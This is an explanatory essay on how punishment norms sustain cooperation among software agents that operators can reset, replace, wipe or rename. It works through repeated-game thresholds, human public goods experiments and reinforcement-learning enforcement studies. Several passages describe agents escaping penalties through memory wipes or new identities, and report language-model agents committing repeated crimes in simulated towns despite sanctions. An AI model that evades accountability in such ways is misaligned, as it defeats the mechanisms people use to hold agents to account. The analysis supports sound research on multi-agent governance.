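# Punishment norms among AI agents that can be reset, replaced or re-created

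## How punishment sustains cooperation, and five ways an agent starts afresh

A punishment norm is a group's shared pattern of which acts its members punish, who does the punishing, and how far everyone complies. Economists and biologists have studied such norms for decades because the norms help explain why people cooperate in large groups, often with strangers, when each person could do better by leaving the work to others. Computer scientists also study them among software agents, which are programs that act on their own to pursue a task and increasingly deal with agents run by other people.

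Most of the theory assumes that an offender will still be there to punish. This is usually true of a person who cheats the neighbours, since a person has one body and one past. A software agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can answer for it. The operator can restart the agent, erase its memory, replace it with another or register it under a new name, often in seconds. Each of these actions interferes with punishment at a different point.

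### The dilemma, for two players and for four

Punishment is an answer to social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* (Pfattheicher and Keller, 2014) gives the example of picnics in a public park. Taking rubbish home is a nuisance, so each visitor is better off leaving it on the grass, but if everyone does so, the park is ruined for everyone.

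The smallest social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player one more point whatever the other does (3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector). But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 point each when they could have had 2.

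Defection can become unprofitable when the game is repeated. Suppose agent A defects in the first round and takes 3 points while agent B gets nothing. B can respond by defecting in every later round, which limits A to at most 1 point a round instead of the 2 it would have earned from continued cooperation. A gains one point once and loses at least one in every later round. Whether that is enough to deter A depends on how likely the later rounds are. The punishment also hurts B, which earns 1 point a round instead of 2 while both agents defect.

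B's reply is a case of direct reciprocity, which means treating a partner according to how it treated you. Indirect reciprocity means treating a partner according to how it treated others, which you know from its reputation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) points out that indirect reciprocity allows cooperation between agents with no common past, but somebody has to observe how agents behave and tell others. Its simplest version, image scoring, is flawed because an agent's standing rises whenever it cooperates and falls whenever it defects, even when it is refusing to cooperate with a known defector.

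In a bigger group, withholding cooperation is also badly aimed, because it hurts the members who did nothing wrong. Hence the interest in costly punishment: paying something oneself to reduce another agent's payoff. The standard laboratory setting is the public goods game. Four players receive 20 tokens each and decide in secret how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and shares it equally among all four, whoever paid in. A player who contributes *c* tokens therefore earns

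20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the total that all four contributed).

Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to the player who contributed it, a loss of 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. If all four players contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player contributes nothing and the rest contribute everything, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24. The free-rider also keeps its original 20, so it ends with 44. Free-riding gains it 12 tokens and leaves each of the others with 8 fewer than if everyone had contributed.

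Now suppose the players can see who contributed what, and each can spend tokens on punishment, with each token removing three from the target. Four tokens bring the free-rider down by 12 to 32, which is what it would have earned by contributing, so making free-riding unprofitable takes more than four. If the three contributors spend one token each, the free-rider loses 9 and ends with 35, still 3 more than if it had contributed. If they spend two each, the free-rider ends with 26, and each contributor drops from 24 to 22.

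Punishers get nothing for their tokens in that round, and they benefit later only if the free-rider starts contributing. Each of the others would then go from 24 to 32 tokens a round, so even a lone punisher who had paid for five tokens of punishment would recover the outlay in one round. But the extra 8 tokens go to every contributor, including those who spent nothing on punishment, so each would rather that the others paid. Enjoying the cooperation that punishment brings while leaving its cost to others is called second-order free-riding. If all three contributors do this, nobody punishes and free-riding is profitable again. Someone could punish those who fail to punish, but that also costs tokens, and Dasgupta and Musolesi note that the regress has no natural end.

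### Why groups punish anyway, and what it costs them

People punish far more readily than this arithmetic predicts. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, also used groups of four, 20 tokens and a return of 0.4, but a different price for punishment. In some sessions they reshuffled the groups every period, so the chance of meeting the same three people in the next period was below 0.05 per cent. In the groups that stayed together, they shuffled the order of players on the screen so that nobody could follow an individual from one period to the next. Everyone knew that the game would last ten periods. Under these conditions, selfish players should neither punish nor contribute. When participants could not punish, 53 to 75 per cent of them contributed nothing in the final period. When they could, average contributions held at 50 to 95 per cent of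 the endowment, and in the groups that stayed together 82.5 per cent of participants gave everything in the last period. Fehr and Gächter attributed this to anger at free-riders.

Even people who free-ride on contributions do not seem to leave punishment to others. In *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018) first identified participants who would contribute nothing however much the others gave, then had them play a one-shot game with punishment. Among the 46 participants who met someone less generous than themselves, 57 per cent of these free-riders punished, compared with 44 per cent of the people disposed to match others' contributions, a difference well within chance. So the supply of punishers among people is fairly robust, for reasons that have little to do with future gain. Software agents have no comparable disposition by default,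 because their readiness to punish depends on their training and instructions.

Punishment also lowers the group's earnings at first. In the worked example, five tokens of punishment destroy 20 tokens of joint earnings (the five spent and the 15 removed). A reformed free-rider adds 12 a round to the total, so the group needs two further rounds to come out ahead. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 people, varying 14 features at once (*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, 2025). Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment. It lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. Across settings, the effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent improvement to a 44 per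 cent loss. The number of rounds was among the better predictors of the effect, though how much a longer game helped depended on whether the players could talk to each other.

Language models have played exactly the game in the worked example. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four open-weight models played it for ten rounds, and the average payoff was 211.7 tokens. A player would have had 200 in a group that never contributed or punished, and 320 in a fully cooperative one, so these groups achieved little of the possible gain. Other groups first played a series of shorter games, after which a separate model wrote up the lessons and added them to the players' instructions. These groups averaged 153.6, less than if everyone had kept their tokens. The lessons came largely from three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where defection had won,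 and the agents applied them to a longer game with punishment, where defection need not win. These models are from the 2024 generation, and newer ones may well play better. Still, the result suggests that what an agent carries over from earlier games can undermine cooperation as well as support it.

A norm helps with some of this. A shared expectation that every contributor spends two tokens is one way to raise the five needed. A norm also identifies who deserves punishment, which matters because agents can just as easily spend their tokens on hurting cooperators. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) defines norms as informal rules that a society enforces, and distinguishes conventions from essential norms. Conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, need no enforcement because nobody gains by deviating alone. Essential norms,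 such as carrying one's litter home, apply where the individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Punishment matters for essential norms, and these are the ones that a reset threatens.

### What a software agent carries from one moment to the next

Most of the agents in this field are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The weights store the agent's policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its policy by trial and error, as an algorithm changes the weights to make actions that led to reward more likely. A language-model agent is a model trained mostly on text and connected to tools, and its weights normally stay fixed while it works.

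Short-term memory is separate from the weights. In a reinforcement-learning agent, it is typically a set of internal values that the network updates at every step. In a language-model agent, it is the text in the model's current input, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any notes that the surrounding software has saved and reloaded. An episode is one bounded run of an environment. When it ends, the environment returns to its starting state, and usually the agents' short-term memory does too.

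A penalty can therefore change an agent's memory or its weights. An agent may remember the penalty and behave better for as long as the memory lasts. Training may instead alter the weights, so that the agent behaves better without remembering why. The events loosely called "resets" differ in which of these they preserve and in how they affect everyone else.

### Five kinds of fresh start

Take the prisoner's dilemma again, at the moment when A has defected, pocketed its 3 points, and B is about to answer in kind.

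An **episode reset** ends the episode before B can respond. Both agents keep their policies in the next episode but usually have no memory of each other. If training is under way, the rewards from the finished episode still shape A's policy, so a penalty affects that policy only if it came before the reset.

In a **respawn**, an agent that others have removed returns to the same running environment. In one berry-harvesting environment that researchers use to study such dilemmas, players can hit each other with a beam. A player hit twice within 50 steps loses 10 points, where a berry is worth 1 or 2, and is out of play for 25 steps. An episode lasts 2,000 steps, so the absence alone is a small loss, but the other players are still there when it returns and can hit it again.

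**Replacement** substitutes another agent, C, for A. B remembers the offence but has nobody to hold responsible. If B defects anyway, C is punished for something it did not do, and A is no worse off. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) illustrate this in *How to Count AIs* with identical twins, one of whom always takes the blame for both. If the other twin does not care about her sister, no amount of punishment will restrain her.

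A **memory wipe** leaves A in the same role with the same weights but no record of what it did. Starting a fresh instance, a copy of the model with the same weights and no record of earlier interactions, has much the same effect. B's reply still reduces the payoff of an agent that is as inclined to defect as before. But to A the reply looks like an unprovoked attack, and A may well retaliate.

It is unclear whether the fresh instance is still "the offender". Arbel and colleagues point out that a copy can include the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the whole conversation so far. An operator may also change all of these piece by piece, with no obvious point where one agent becomes another. They answer the question by looking at goals. A penalty on one copy does not deter another with different goals, but if either copy's success would satisfy the goals of both,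 the penalty has to fall on both.

After a **change of identity** with memory intact, the offender remembers what it did but the others see a stranger. This is nearly the reverse of a wipe, after which only the others know what happened. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can exploit a good reputation by cheating once and then start again from a worse position. Economists call this whitewashing when the agent takes a new name. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the same worry in terms of cloning, and treats it as the main obstacle to holding individual agents to account.

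| Event | What the offender keeps | What the others keep | Does the penalty still reach the offender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episode reset | Its policy; usually no short-term memory | Their policies; usually no short-term memory | An earlier penalty does if training uses that episode's rewards; a reply still to come lapses |
| Respawn within an episode | Its policy and usually its memory | Everything, including memory of the offence | Yes, if the others recognise it when it returns |
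| Replacement by another agent | Whatever it gained, but no place in the group | Everything | No; later punishment falls on the newcomer |
| Memory wipe or fresh instance | Its policy, and its name if the operator leaves that alone | Everything | It lowers the payoff, but the agent cannot connect the loss with the offence |
| Change of identity, memory intact | Its policy, its memory and its gains | Memories of a name that nobody now uses | No, unless someone links the new name to the old |

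The table describes each event separately, but an operator can combine them. For instance, if an operator starts a fresh instance under a new name, the instance doesn't remember past interactions and other agents can't link it to them.

### What enforcement needs

Written rules still have to be enforced. Emergence World, a simulated town of language-model agents, had a constitution, a police station and a tool for reporting crimes, but by design a report had no effect. Outcomes varied enormously with the model, and the town running on xAI's Grok lost all ten agents within four days. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town with Grok agents and added sanctions, which makes it possible to see the four parts of enforcement separately.

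Some agents must be willing to punish, but even in a stable group each has an incentive to leave that burden to others (second-order free-riding). A reset can make this worse, because an agent that will not be around to benefit from the improved behaviour has less reason to punish.

Punishment requires a record of the offence, whether in the victim's memory, in gossip or in a log. In the rebuilt town, victims who could file reports from anywhere proved 92 per cent of them when a shared, signed record of every action was available, compared with 42 per cent when they had only witnesses. An episode reset usually destroys a record that exists only in the agents' memories. When an agent gets a new name, the record remains but is no longer linked to that agent.

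The penalty has to reach the offender, and replacement is the clearest case in which it does not. Even a complete public log does not help if the agent it identifies has left and only its successor can be punished.

The offender's behaviour also has to respond to punishment, through memory, training, or a policy that already takes the threat of punishment into account. This condition is easy to overlook because we tend to assume it of people. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that sanctions did not change the behaviour of the agents they sanctioned. In one of their studies, the median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Most of those crimes came from a single agent whose prompt had pushed it towards crime, so the finding may not carry over to agents without such a push. But that agent reoffended even though its name, its place in the town and the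 record of its crimes were all intact.

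## The chance of meeting again and the threshold for enforcement

Agent B's threat to defect permanently deters agent A only if A expects enough later rounds. Game theorists express this with the continuation probability, δ, the chance that another round follows the current one. If δ is 0.8, the next round has an 80 per cent chance of happening, the one after it has a 64 per cent chance, and the game lasts four more rounds on average.

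### Two agents that never forget

Suppose both agents follow a rule known as the grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect for good. An agent that goes on cooperating with such a partner can expect

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)

points from now on. An agent that defects now gets 3 points at once and 1 in each later round, which comes to

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In each later round, the defector earns one point less than it would by cooperating, and the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). At δ = 1/2 that number is one, so the defector's expected loss equals the one point it gained by defecting.

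If defecting brings a one-off gain *g* and each later round of punishment lowers the defector's payoff by *h*, deterrence requires δ ≥ *g*/(*g* + *h*). If a lone defector earned 4 points instead of 3, the gain would be 2 and the threshold would rise to 2/3. In the four-player game with the common pot, a free-rider gains 12 tokens once. If the other three then stop contributing for good, it earns 20 tokens a round instead of 32, so it loses 12 each round and the threshold is again 1/2. But withholding contributions also hurts the other contributors, and *When Punishment Pays* points out that reciprocity for this reason works in pairs and breaks down in larger groups. A fine that takes effect in the same round can make free-riding unprofitable whatever δ is, but the punisher then needs later rounds to recover what it spent on the fine.

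B's threat is credible in one sense, because B has no better reply to an agent that is going to defect anyway. But once A has defected, both agents earn 1 point a round when they could earn 2, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the defection. If A expects this, the threat does little to deter it. Economists call this the problem of renegotiation, and it is presumably worse where an operator can clear the record with one command.

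### When the offence can be forgotten

The derivation assumed that B never forgets. Let *s* be the probability, in each round, that the record of the offence survives into that round, given that it had survived until then. Once it is lost, B treats A as a cooperator and both go back to earning 2. (Assume that they share the record, so that both know when it has gone.)

A still gains one point by defecting. It loses a point in the next round only if that round takes place and the record survives, which has probability δ*s*. It loses another in the round after with probability (δ*s*)², and so on. Rounds after the record has gone make no difference to the comparison, because A earns 2 in them either way. The expected loss is therefore

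δ*s* + (δ*s*)² + (δ*s*)³ + … = δ*s*/(1 − δ*s*),

and this is at least 1 if δ*s* ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.8, *s* must be at least 0.625. If the record survives each round with a probability of only 0.5, then δ*s* is 0.4, A expects to lose two thirds of a point, and defecting pays.

| Continuation probability δ | Expected later rounds | Lowest *s* that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
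| 0.8 | 4 | 0.625 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.505 |

A long future can make up for some forgetting, but if the record is more likely to vanish than to survive each round, no δ is high enough for enforcement to work, even in a game that never ends. A wiped log and an undetected change of name both lower *s*, and the cause makes no difference to A.

Failing to notice an offence weakens deterrence less than forgetting it, because a missed offence lets A escape one punishment, while forgetting shortens every punishment. Suppose that B notices the defection with probability *q* and then never forgets it. A's expected loss is *q* × δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 at *q* = 0.25 when δ = 0.8. So B could miss three quarters of all defections and still deter A, but it would fail to deter A if it lost the record in more than three rounds out of eight.

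Detection can still be too rare for punishment to support cooperation. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010) reports a public goods game in which punishment took effect only with some probability. When that probability was low, the option to punish did not raise cooperation.

### Above the threshold, cooperation is only possible

When δ*s* is above 1/2, two agents that both follow the grim trigger have no reason to depart from it. The same is true of two agents that always defect, since neither gains by cooperating alone. The folk theorem generalises this. If δ is high enough, self-interested players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it, which is 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma above. Steady cooperation qualifies, but so does an arrangement in which A defects every fourth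 round and B tolerates it under threat of something worse. The theorem doesn't predict which of these patterns a group will enforce.

Experiments with people bear this out. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had students play many repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, the probability of another was 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. Students earned 50 points for defecting alone, 25 each for mutual defection, and 32, 40 or 48 each for mutual cooperation. By the formula above, the thresholds for δ were 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08. Cooperation dwindled with experience when δ was below the threshold. When δ was above it, cooperation grew only in some cases, and it took hold only when conditions were much more favorable than the threshold required.

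One likely reason is that nobody can be sure a partner is willing to cooperate at all. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, suppose A thinks B is equally likely to follow the grim trigger and to defect always. If A starts by cooperating, it loses one point when B always defects, and it has to make up for that loss when B follows the grim trigger. This requires δ ≥ 2/3, whereas 1/2 was enough before. An agent that knows nothing about its partner thus needs a higher chance of meeting again than one that has seen its partner cooperate.

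### A last round that everyone can see coming

All this assumed that the players never know which round is the last. Suppose instead that the two agents will play exactly ten rounds and both know it. In round ten neither can be punished later, so both defect. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Two agents that follow it earn 10 points each over the ten rounds, instead of the 20 each they would have earned by cooperating.

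Costly punishment does not change the conclusion, according to Fehr and Gächter, because a selfish player will not pay to punish in the last round. Nothing deters free-riding in that round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. But this argument holds only if every player is selfish and rational and knows that all the others are too. *The Dose Does it* (Rockenbach and Wolff, 2019) cites an argument by Kreps and colleagues (1982) that without this knowledge, even a selfish player may do well to cooperate early on, in case the other player is a reciprocator. Fehr and Gächter also mention a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen in which players can expel a defector, and selfish players then cooperate in every round except the last.

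People contribute to public goods even when backward induction implies that they should give nothing from the first round. Fehr and Gächter report that in 12 experiments without punishment, surveyed by Fehr and Schmidt, contributions began at 40 to 60 per cent of the endowment, but 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the last round. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) tested whether contributions fall because people take some rounds to learn that free-riding pays. His participants played ten rounds in groups of five, and then he restarted the game without warning. Contributions went back up, and the recovery lasted longer in groups that stayed together than in groups that he reshuffled. A restart can evidently revive cooperation by giving people more rounds to play, even though they remember the earlier ones.

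A longer horizon also changes whether punishment is worthwhile. *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (Gächter, Renner and Sefton, 2008) tested fixed groups of three people, with 20 tokens each, over either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Earlier experiments had suggested that punishment costs more than it brings in, but the team suspected that those experiments had been too short, according to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a news report on the study. Over 50 rounds, players who could punish earned a lot more than players who could not, as Bryner reports in *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*. They contributed more, and after a while they rarely had to punish, because the threat was enough. In the final rounds, however, people tested what they could get away with, or punished with impunity, once nobody could retaliate, according to National Geographic's *Why punishment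 is worth it in the end*.

Engelmann and Nikiforakis object that the players in this experiment had only limited ways to punish. Real offenders can retaliate, and the effects of retaliation are a separate question.

### Enforcement among strangers

An agent can retaliate against another that wronged it only if the two meet again and it recognises the offender. In a large population, neither is likely. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that strangers can still deter each other if every victim retaliates against whomever it meets next.

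Take four agents that form new random pairs in each round and cannot tell their partners apart. Each cooperates until it has met a defection or has defected itself, and from then on it defects against everyone. Now A defects against B. In the next round A and B meet each other with a probability of 1/3, and then both defect and earn 1 point each. Otherwise they meet the two agents that are still cooperating, take 3 points from each, and by the end of that round all four have turned to defection. If *W* is what A can expect from the start of this second round, then

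*W* = 1/3 × (1 + δ*W*) + 2/3 × (3 + δ/(1 − δ)).

Cooperating is better if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ*W*. This simplifies to 2δ² + 3δ ≥ 3, which holds when δ is at least about 0.69. The threshold is higher than the 0.5 for a fixed pair because A can exploit another cooperator before its own defection leads others to defect against it.

B must also be willing to pass the defection on. It could cooperate for a round to slow the spread, since it too will suffer when everybody defects. With these payoffs, cooperating would lose B one point immediately and gain it less than half a point from the delay, so B defects. If cooperators lost very little when cheated, victims might prefer to keep cooperating, and the deterrent would disappear. Kandori's result therefore requires this loss to be large enough.

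Enforcement is harder in larger groups. If defection spreads at the average rate, it takes about six rounds to reach half of a group of a hundred agents. Until then A mostly meets cooperators, so the threshold for enforcement rises to about 0.89.

Accidents matter even more than size. Suppose each agent defects by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds. On average, the first mistake comes after about 25 rounds in a group of four and within two rounds in a group of a hundred. The victims cannot tell a mistake from an offence, so cooperation collapses for good in both groups. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) addresses this by adding a random signal that everyone sees and that occasionally returns the whole group to cooperation. In the four-agent example, if the punishment survives each round with probability *s*, the condition becomes δ*s* ≥ 0.69.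 At δ = 0.8, *s* must then be at least 0.86, compared with 0.625 for a fixed pair, so cooperation among strangers tolerates far less forgetting than cooperation between partners.

Wiping every agent's memory at the same moment would work like Ellison's signal. Wiping only one agent's memory would do little, because that agent would soon meet a defector and start defecting again.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people enforce cooperation this way. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, cite an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which participants cooperated in fixed pairs but not with anonymous strangers, although neither game had a known end. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation among Strangers under the Shadow of the Future*, found considerable cooperation among strangers in groups of only four people with a 95 per cent chance of another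 round. Some ways of monitoring and punishing raised cooperation further. Most participants, however, were selective in whom they punished, whereas Kandori's rule requires punishing everyone for what one agent did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that strangers can cooperate, but weaker evidence that they do so through contagion.

### Punishing people one will not meet again

People in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish others even when they had almost no chance of meeting the same group again, although on the reasoning so far nobody should pay to punish a stranger. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

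| Groups | No punishment, all periods | With punishment, all periods | No punishment, last period | With punishment, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for ten periods | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled every period | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Being able to punish raised contributions more than staying in the same group did. Participants in the reshuffled groups still had a small chance of meeting again, so Fehr and Gächter ran two more sessions in which participants knew they would meet each other exactly once in each condition. Contributions were not significantly lower than in the reshuffled groups, and people punished in much the same way.

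The last period is the most informative because nothing follows it, so everyone plays the same game. Yet the fixed groups gave 18.2 tokens and the reshuffled groups 12.3. The difference must come from the players' earlier experience, but not from a record of who had free-ridden, because the shuffled screens ruled that out. The fixed groups had time to settle on a standard. In those groups, 57 per cent of contributions fell within two tokens of the others' average, compared with 26 per cent in the reshuffled groups. Players punished departures from that standard. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about two thirds of that period's income.

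People might punish someone they will not meet again for several reasons. They might hope to improve the offender for the benefit of others, as when A punishes B and B later behaves better towards somebody else (Elster 2005). In 78 per cent of the 368 cases in which Fehr and Gächter's reshuffled players were punished for giving less than everything, they gave more in the next period, by an average of 3.8 tokens, and this went to different people. Punishers might also mistake a single encounter for the start of a relationship. Fehr and Henrich, who call the willingness to punish strangers strong reciprocity, discuss the view that it is a habit left over from life in small, lasting groups. Or people might simply want free-riders to suffer.

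Fudenberg and Pathak separated these motives by varying when participants learned how much they had been punished. All 132 participants played the four-player game with the common pot and changed groups every period. In the ordinary version, they learned of their punishment after each period. In the delayed version, they learned of it only after all ten, when they could no longer respond. Anyone who punished to reform the offender should have stopped in the delayed version, and participants had less reason to be confused about the length of the relationship. But punishment did not fall. In the first period, 35 per cent of participants punished somebody in the delayed version, against 20 per cent in the ordinary one. Contributions were also higher in the delayed version, at 60 to 65 per cent of the endowment compared with 35 to 45.

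I would not make much of the delayed version's better results, since only two of the six sessions used the ordinary version, and one of those two gave results much like those of a delayed session held on the same day. The more important result is that delay did no harm. People punished even though they could not change the offender's behaviour, and others contributed without having felt a penalty, apparently because they expected one.

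Fehr and Gächter's own explanation, anger, remains the best candidate for the motive. They asked 33 people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 francs. If the others had given 14 to 18 francs, the median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. If they had given 3 to 7, it was 4. The contribution was the same in both cases, so people were reacting to how far it fell below what the others gave.

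The formula includes only what a punished offender loses in later rounds, and it is based on the assumption that an agent will punish only if it gains by doing so. It leaves out people's taste for punishing free-riders and their expectation that others share it, which can make up for a δ close to zero. When Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment after ten periods without it, contributions jumped in the next period, before anyone had time to learn from being punished. Agents that punish only when they expect to recover what they spend on it would not punish strangers, and other agents would soon learn this.

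### How the first rounds shape the later ones

Punishment can greatly reduce earnings at first. In the first period of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups that could punish earned about 40 per cent less than groups that could not. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth period onwards, but reshuffled groups did so only in the last two of the ten periods. If a fixed group had broken up after three periods, punishment would only have reduced its earnings.

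That calculation assumes that everyone starts each period with 20 tokens, however much they lost in the last one. Rockenbach and Wolff dropped this assumption. In their 20-round game, players kept what they had earned and could contribute from it in the next round, with a bonus of two tokens each time. Losses therefore compound: if the group contributes everything from then on, its wealth grows by 60 per cent a round, and a token that somebody destroys in the first round would have become about 7,500 by the end. Each player also kept the same identifying letter throughout, so offenders and punishers could recognise each other.

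Only a few groups did well over the long run. When players punished low contributors heavily in the first round, the targets often retaliated at once, and the group stayed poor. Free-riding spread in groups where nobody punished. The successful groups punished cautiously, and the people they punished did not retaliate. Rockenbach and Wolff conclude that success depended on a shared idea, present from the start, of when and how much to punish. The experiment had nine groups in each version of the game and did not control how heavily anyone punished, so it cannot show that milder punishment in the first round would have helped the groups that failed. The groups that punished harshly may have been quarrelsome anyway. But the danger of retaliation is well supported. When Nikiforakis let players punish those who had punished them, in a game modelled on Fehr and Gächter's, contributions fell steadily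 towards zero in both fixed and reshuffled groups, about as fast as when nobody could punish.

How much people contribute at the start can matter too. In *The seeds of success*, Gürdal, Torul and Yahşi (2025) had 15 groups in Istanbul play ten rounds with punishment. Groups that contributed more than about 44 per cent of their tokens in the first round were still contributing at least 61 per cent in the last, while groups that started low stayed low. The researchers then simulated the groups from their actual first-round contributions, giving every player the same simple rules for adjusting contributions and punishing, estimated from the data. For most groups, the simulation reproduced the course of the next nine rounds. Different starting points are therefore enough to produce lasting differences between groups, even if their members are otherwise alike.

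Rockenbach and Wolff, by contrast, found that first-round contributions predicted a group's success only when players could not punish each other. When they could, success depended on how they used punishment. The two games differ in many ways, including whether players can recognise each other, so it is hard to say why the results disagree.

Experience from before a group forms can also set the level of cooperation it starts from. Herrmann and colleagues had earlier run the same game at the same university in Istanbul, but their participants first played ten rounds without punishment. When punishment then became available, they gave 6.5 tokens in the first round and averaged 7.1 over the whole game. Participants in Gürdal and colleagues' groups, who had no such history, gave 9.1 and averaged 10.9. The earlier participants had learned in one game that cooperation fails, and they applied that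 lesson to another game where cooperation could have succeeded. The language models that took notes on short games in Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment made much the same mistake. A group whose members bring such a lesson with them would do better if they forgot it.

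## How reinforcement-learning agents learn to punish

A reinforcement-learning agent starts with random weights, so at first it acts at random, with no anger at free-riders and no notion of punishment. If it ends up punishing others, punishing must at some point have raised its own reward. This is hard to arrange, and in most of the successful experiments the researchers give the agents extra reward for punishing.

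### Why punishing is hard to learn

In many of these experiments, agents move around a grid, collect berries or apples for points, and can fire a beam at a nearby agent. The beam takes points from the target or puts it out of play for a while. The agent that fires it also loses points, or time it could have spent collecting food. The environment doesn't label the beam as a punishment, so the learning algorithm handles firing it like any other action, such as turning left.

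Suppose agent A eats from a patch of apples that the group should leave to regrow, and agent B happens to hit A with the beam. B loses points at once. The hit also lowers A's reward, so the algorithm makes A slightly less likely to eat from the patch again. A's behaviour changes noticeably only after many such hits. The patch then recovers, which benefits B and every agent that never fired. But thousands of episodes may have passed by then, and the algorithm cannot credit the recovery to B's early shots. It has long since trained B to stop firing, because each shot lost points.

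A has a similar problem learning to comply. If it leaves the patch alone, it gives up some apples, and it avoids a penalty only if the others reliably punish eating. While the others fire at random, they hit A equally often whether or not it eats. So agents don't learn to comply until others punish eating reliably, but punishing brings no benefit until others have learned to comply.

Discounting adds to the difficulty. The algorithms multiply a reward that arrives *t* steps later by γ*ᵗ*, where the discount factor γ is a number just below 1. In training, γ plays the same role as the continuation probability δ in a repeated game. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a point received 100 steps later counts as 0.37 of a point, and one received 1,000 steps later counts for practically nothing.

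### A berry game in which enforcement pays

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, got around this by making each act of punishment profitable. In each episode, eight agents from a population of 12 foraged for 1,000 steps. Berries came in 24 colours, were worth 4 points each and regrew quickly, so the agents hardly competed for them. One colour was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, every berry it ate was worth only 1 point. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to tell which one had caused the loss. Populations without any rule never learned to avoid the poison.

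In a second version, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that fired the beam lost 20 points, and its target lost 35. If the target was marked, the agent that fired received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. Otherwise it got nothing back. The environment's rules thus defined the offence and rewarded agents for punishing it. Köster and colleagues compare this with medieval Iceland, where an official called the lawspeaker declared the rules and private individuals enforced them.

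Firing at agents without checking whether they are marked gains points on average only if more than four in seven targets are marked, because 35 times the marked share must exceed 20. Otherwise, agents first have to learn to tell marked targets from unmarked ones. Once they can, deterrence is easy. A taboo berry is worth at most 4 points and an agent that is hit loses 35, so an unmarked agent loses points on average by eating one if its chance of being hit is above about 11 per cent.

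The populations learned in the order this suggests. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and punishment increased. They began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and punishment then declined because there were fewer offenders.

The best-known result comes from a third version, which added a taboo on a harmless berry. Populations with both taboos were consistently better at avoiding the poison than populations with one, even though this "silly rule" should only have wasted effort, since each justified punishment leaves the group 20 points worse off. At first, agents with two taboos ate more taboo berries and punished each other more, but both figures later fell faster and to a lower level than in populations with one taboo.

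The second taboo probably helps agents learn to punish by giving them more practice. A punishing agent sees no difference between violations of the two taboos, so the second one gives it more marked targets to learn from. Some populations with a single taboo went back to firing at unmarked agents after they had learned not to, but no population with two taboos did. The extra rule was also easy to obey because 22 other colours remained.

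According to the abstract of the 2022 journal version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the second taboo improves the group's overall returns. In the 2020 results, it did so only in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the advantage in total reward was statistically significant in the third and fourth. The size of this advantage also depended on the number of players, the number of berry types and the delay before the poison took effect, but it did not rise steadily with any of them.

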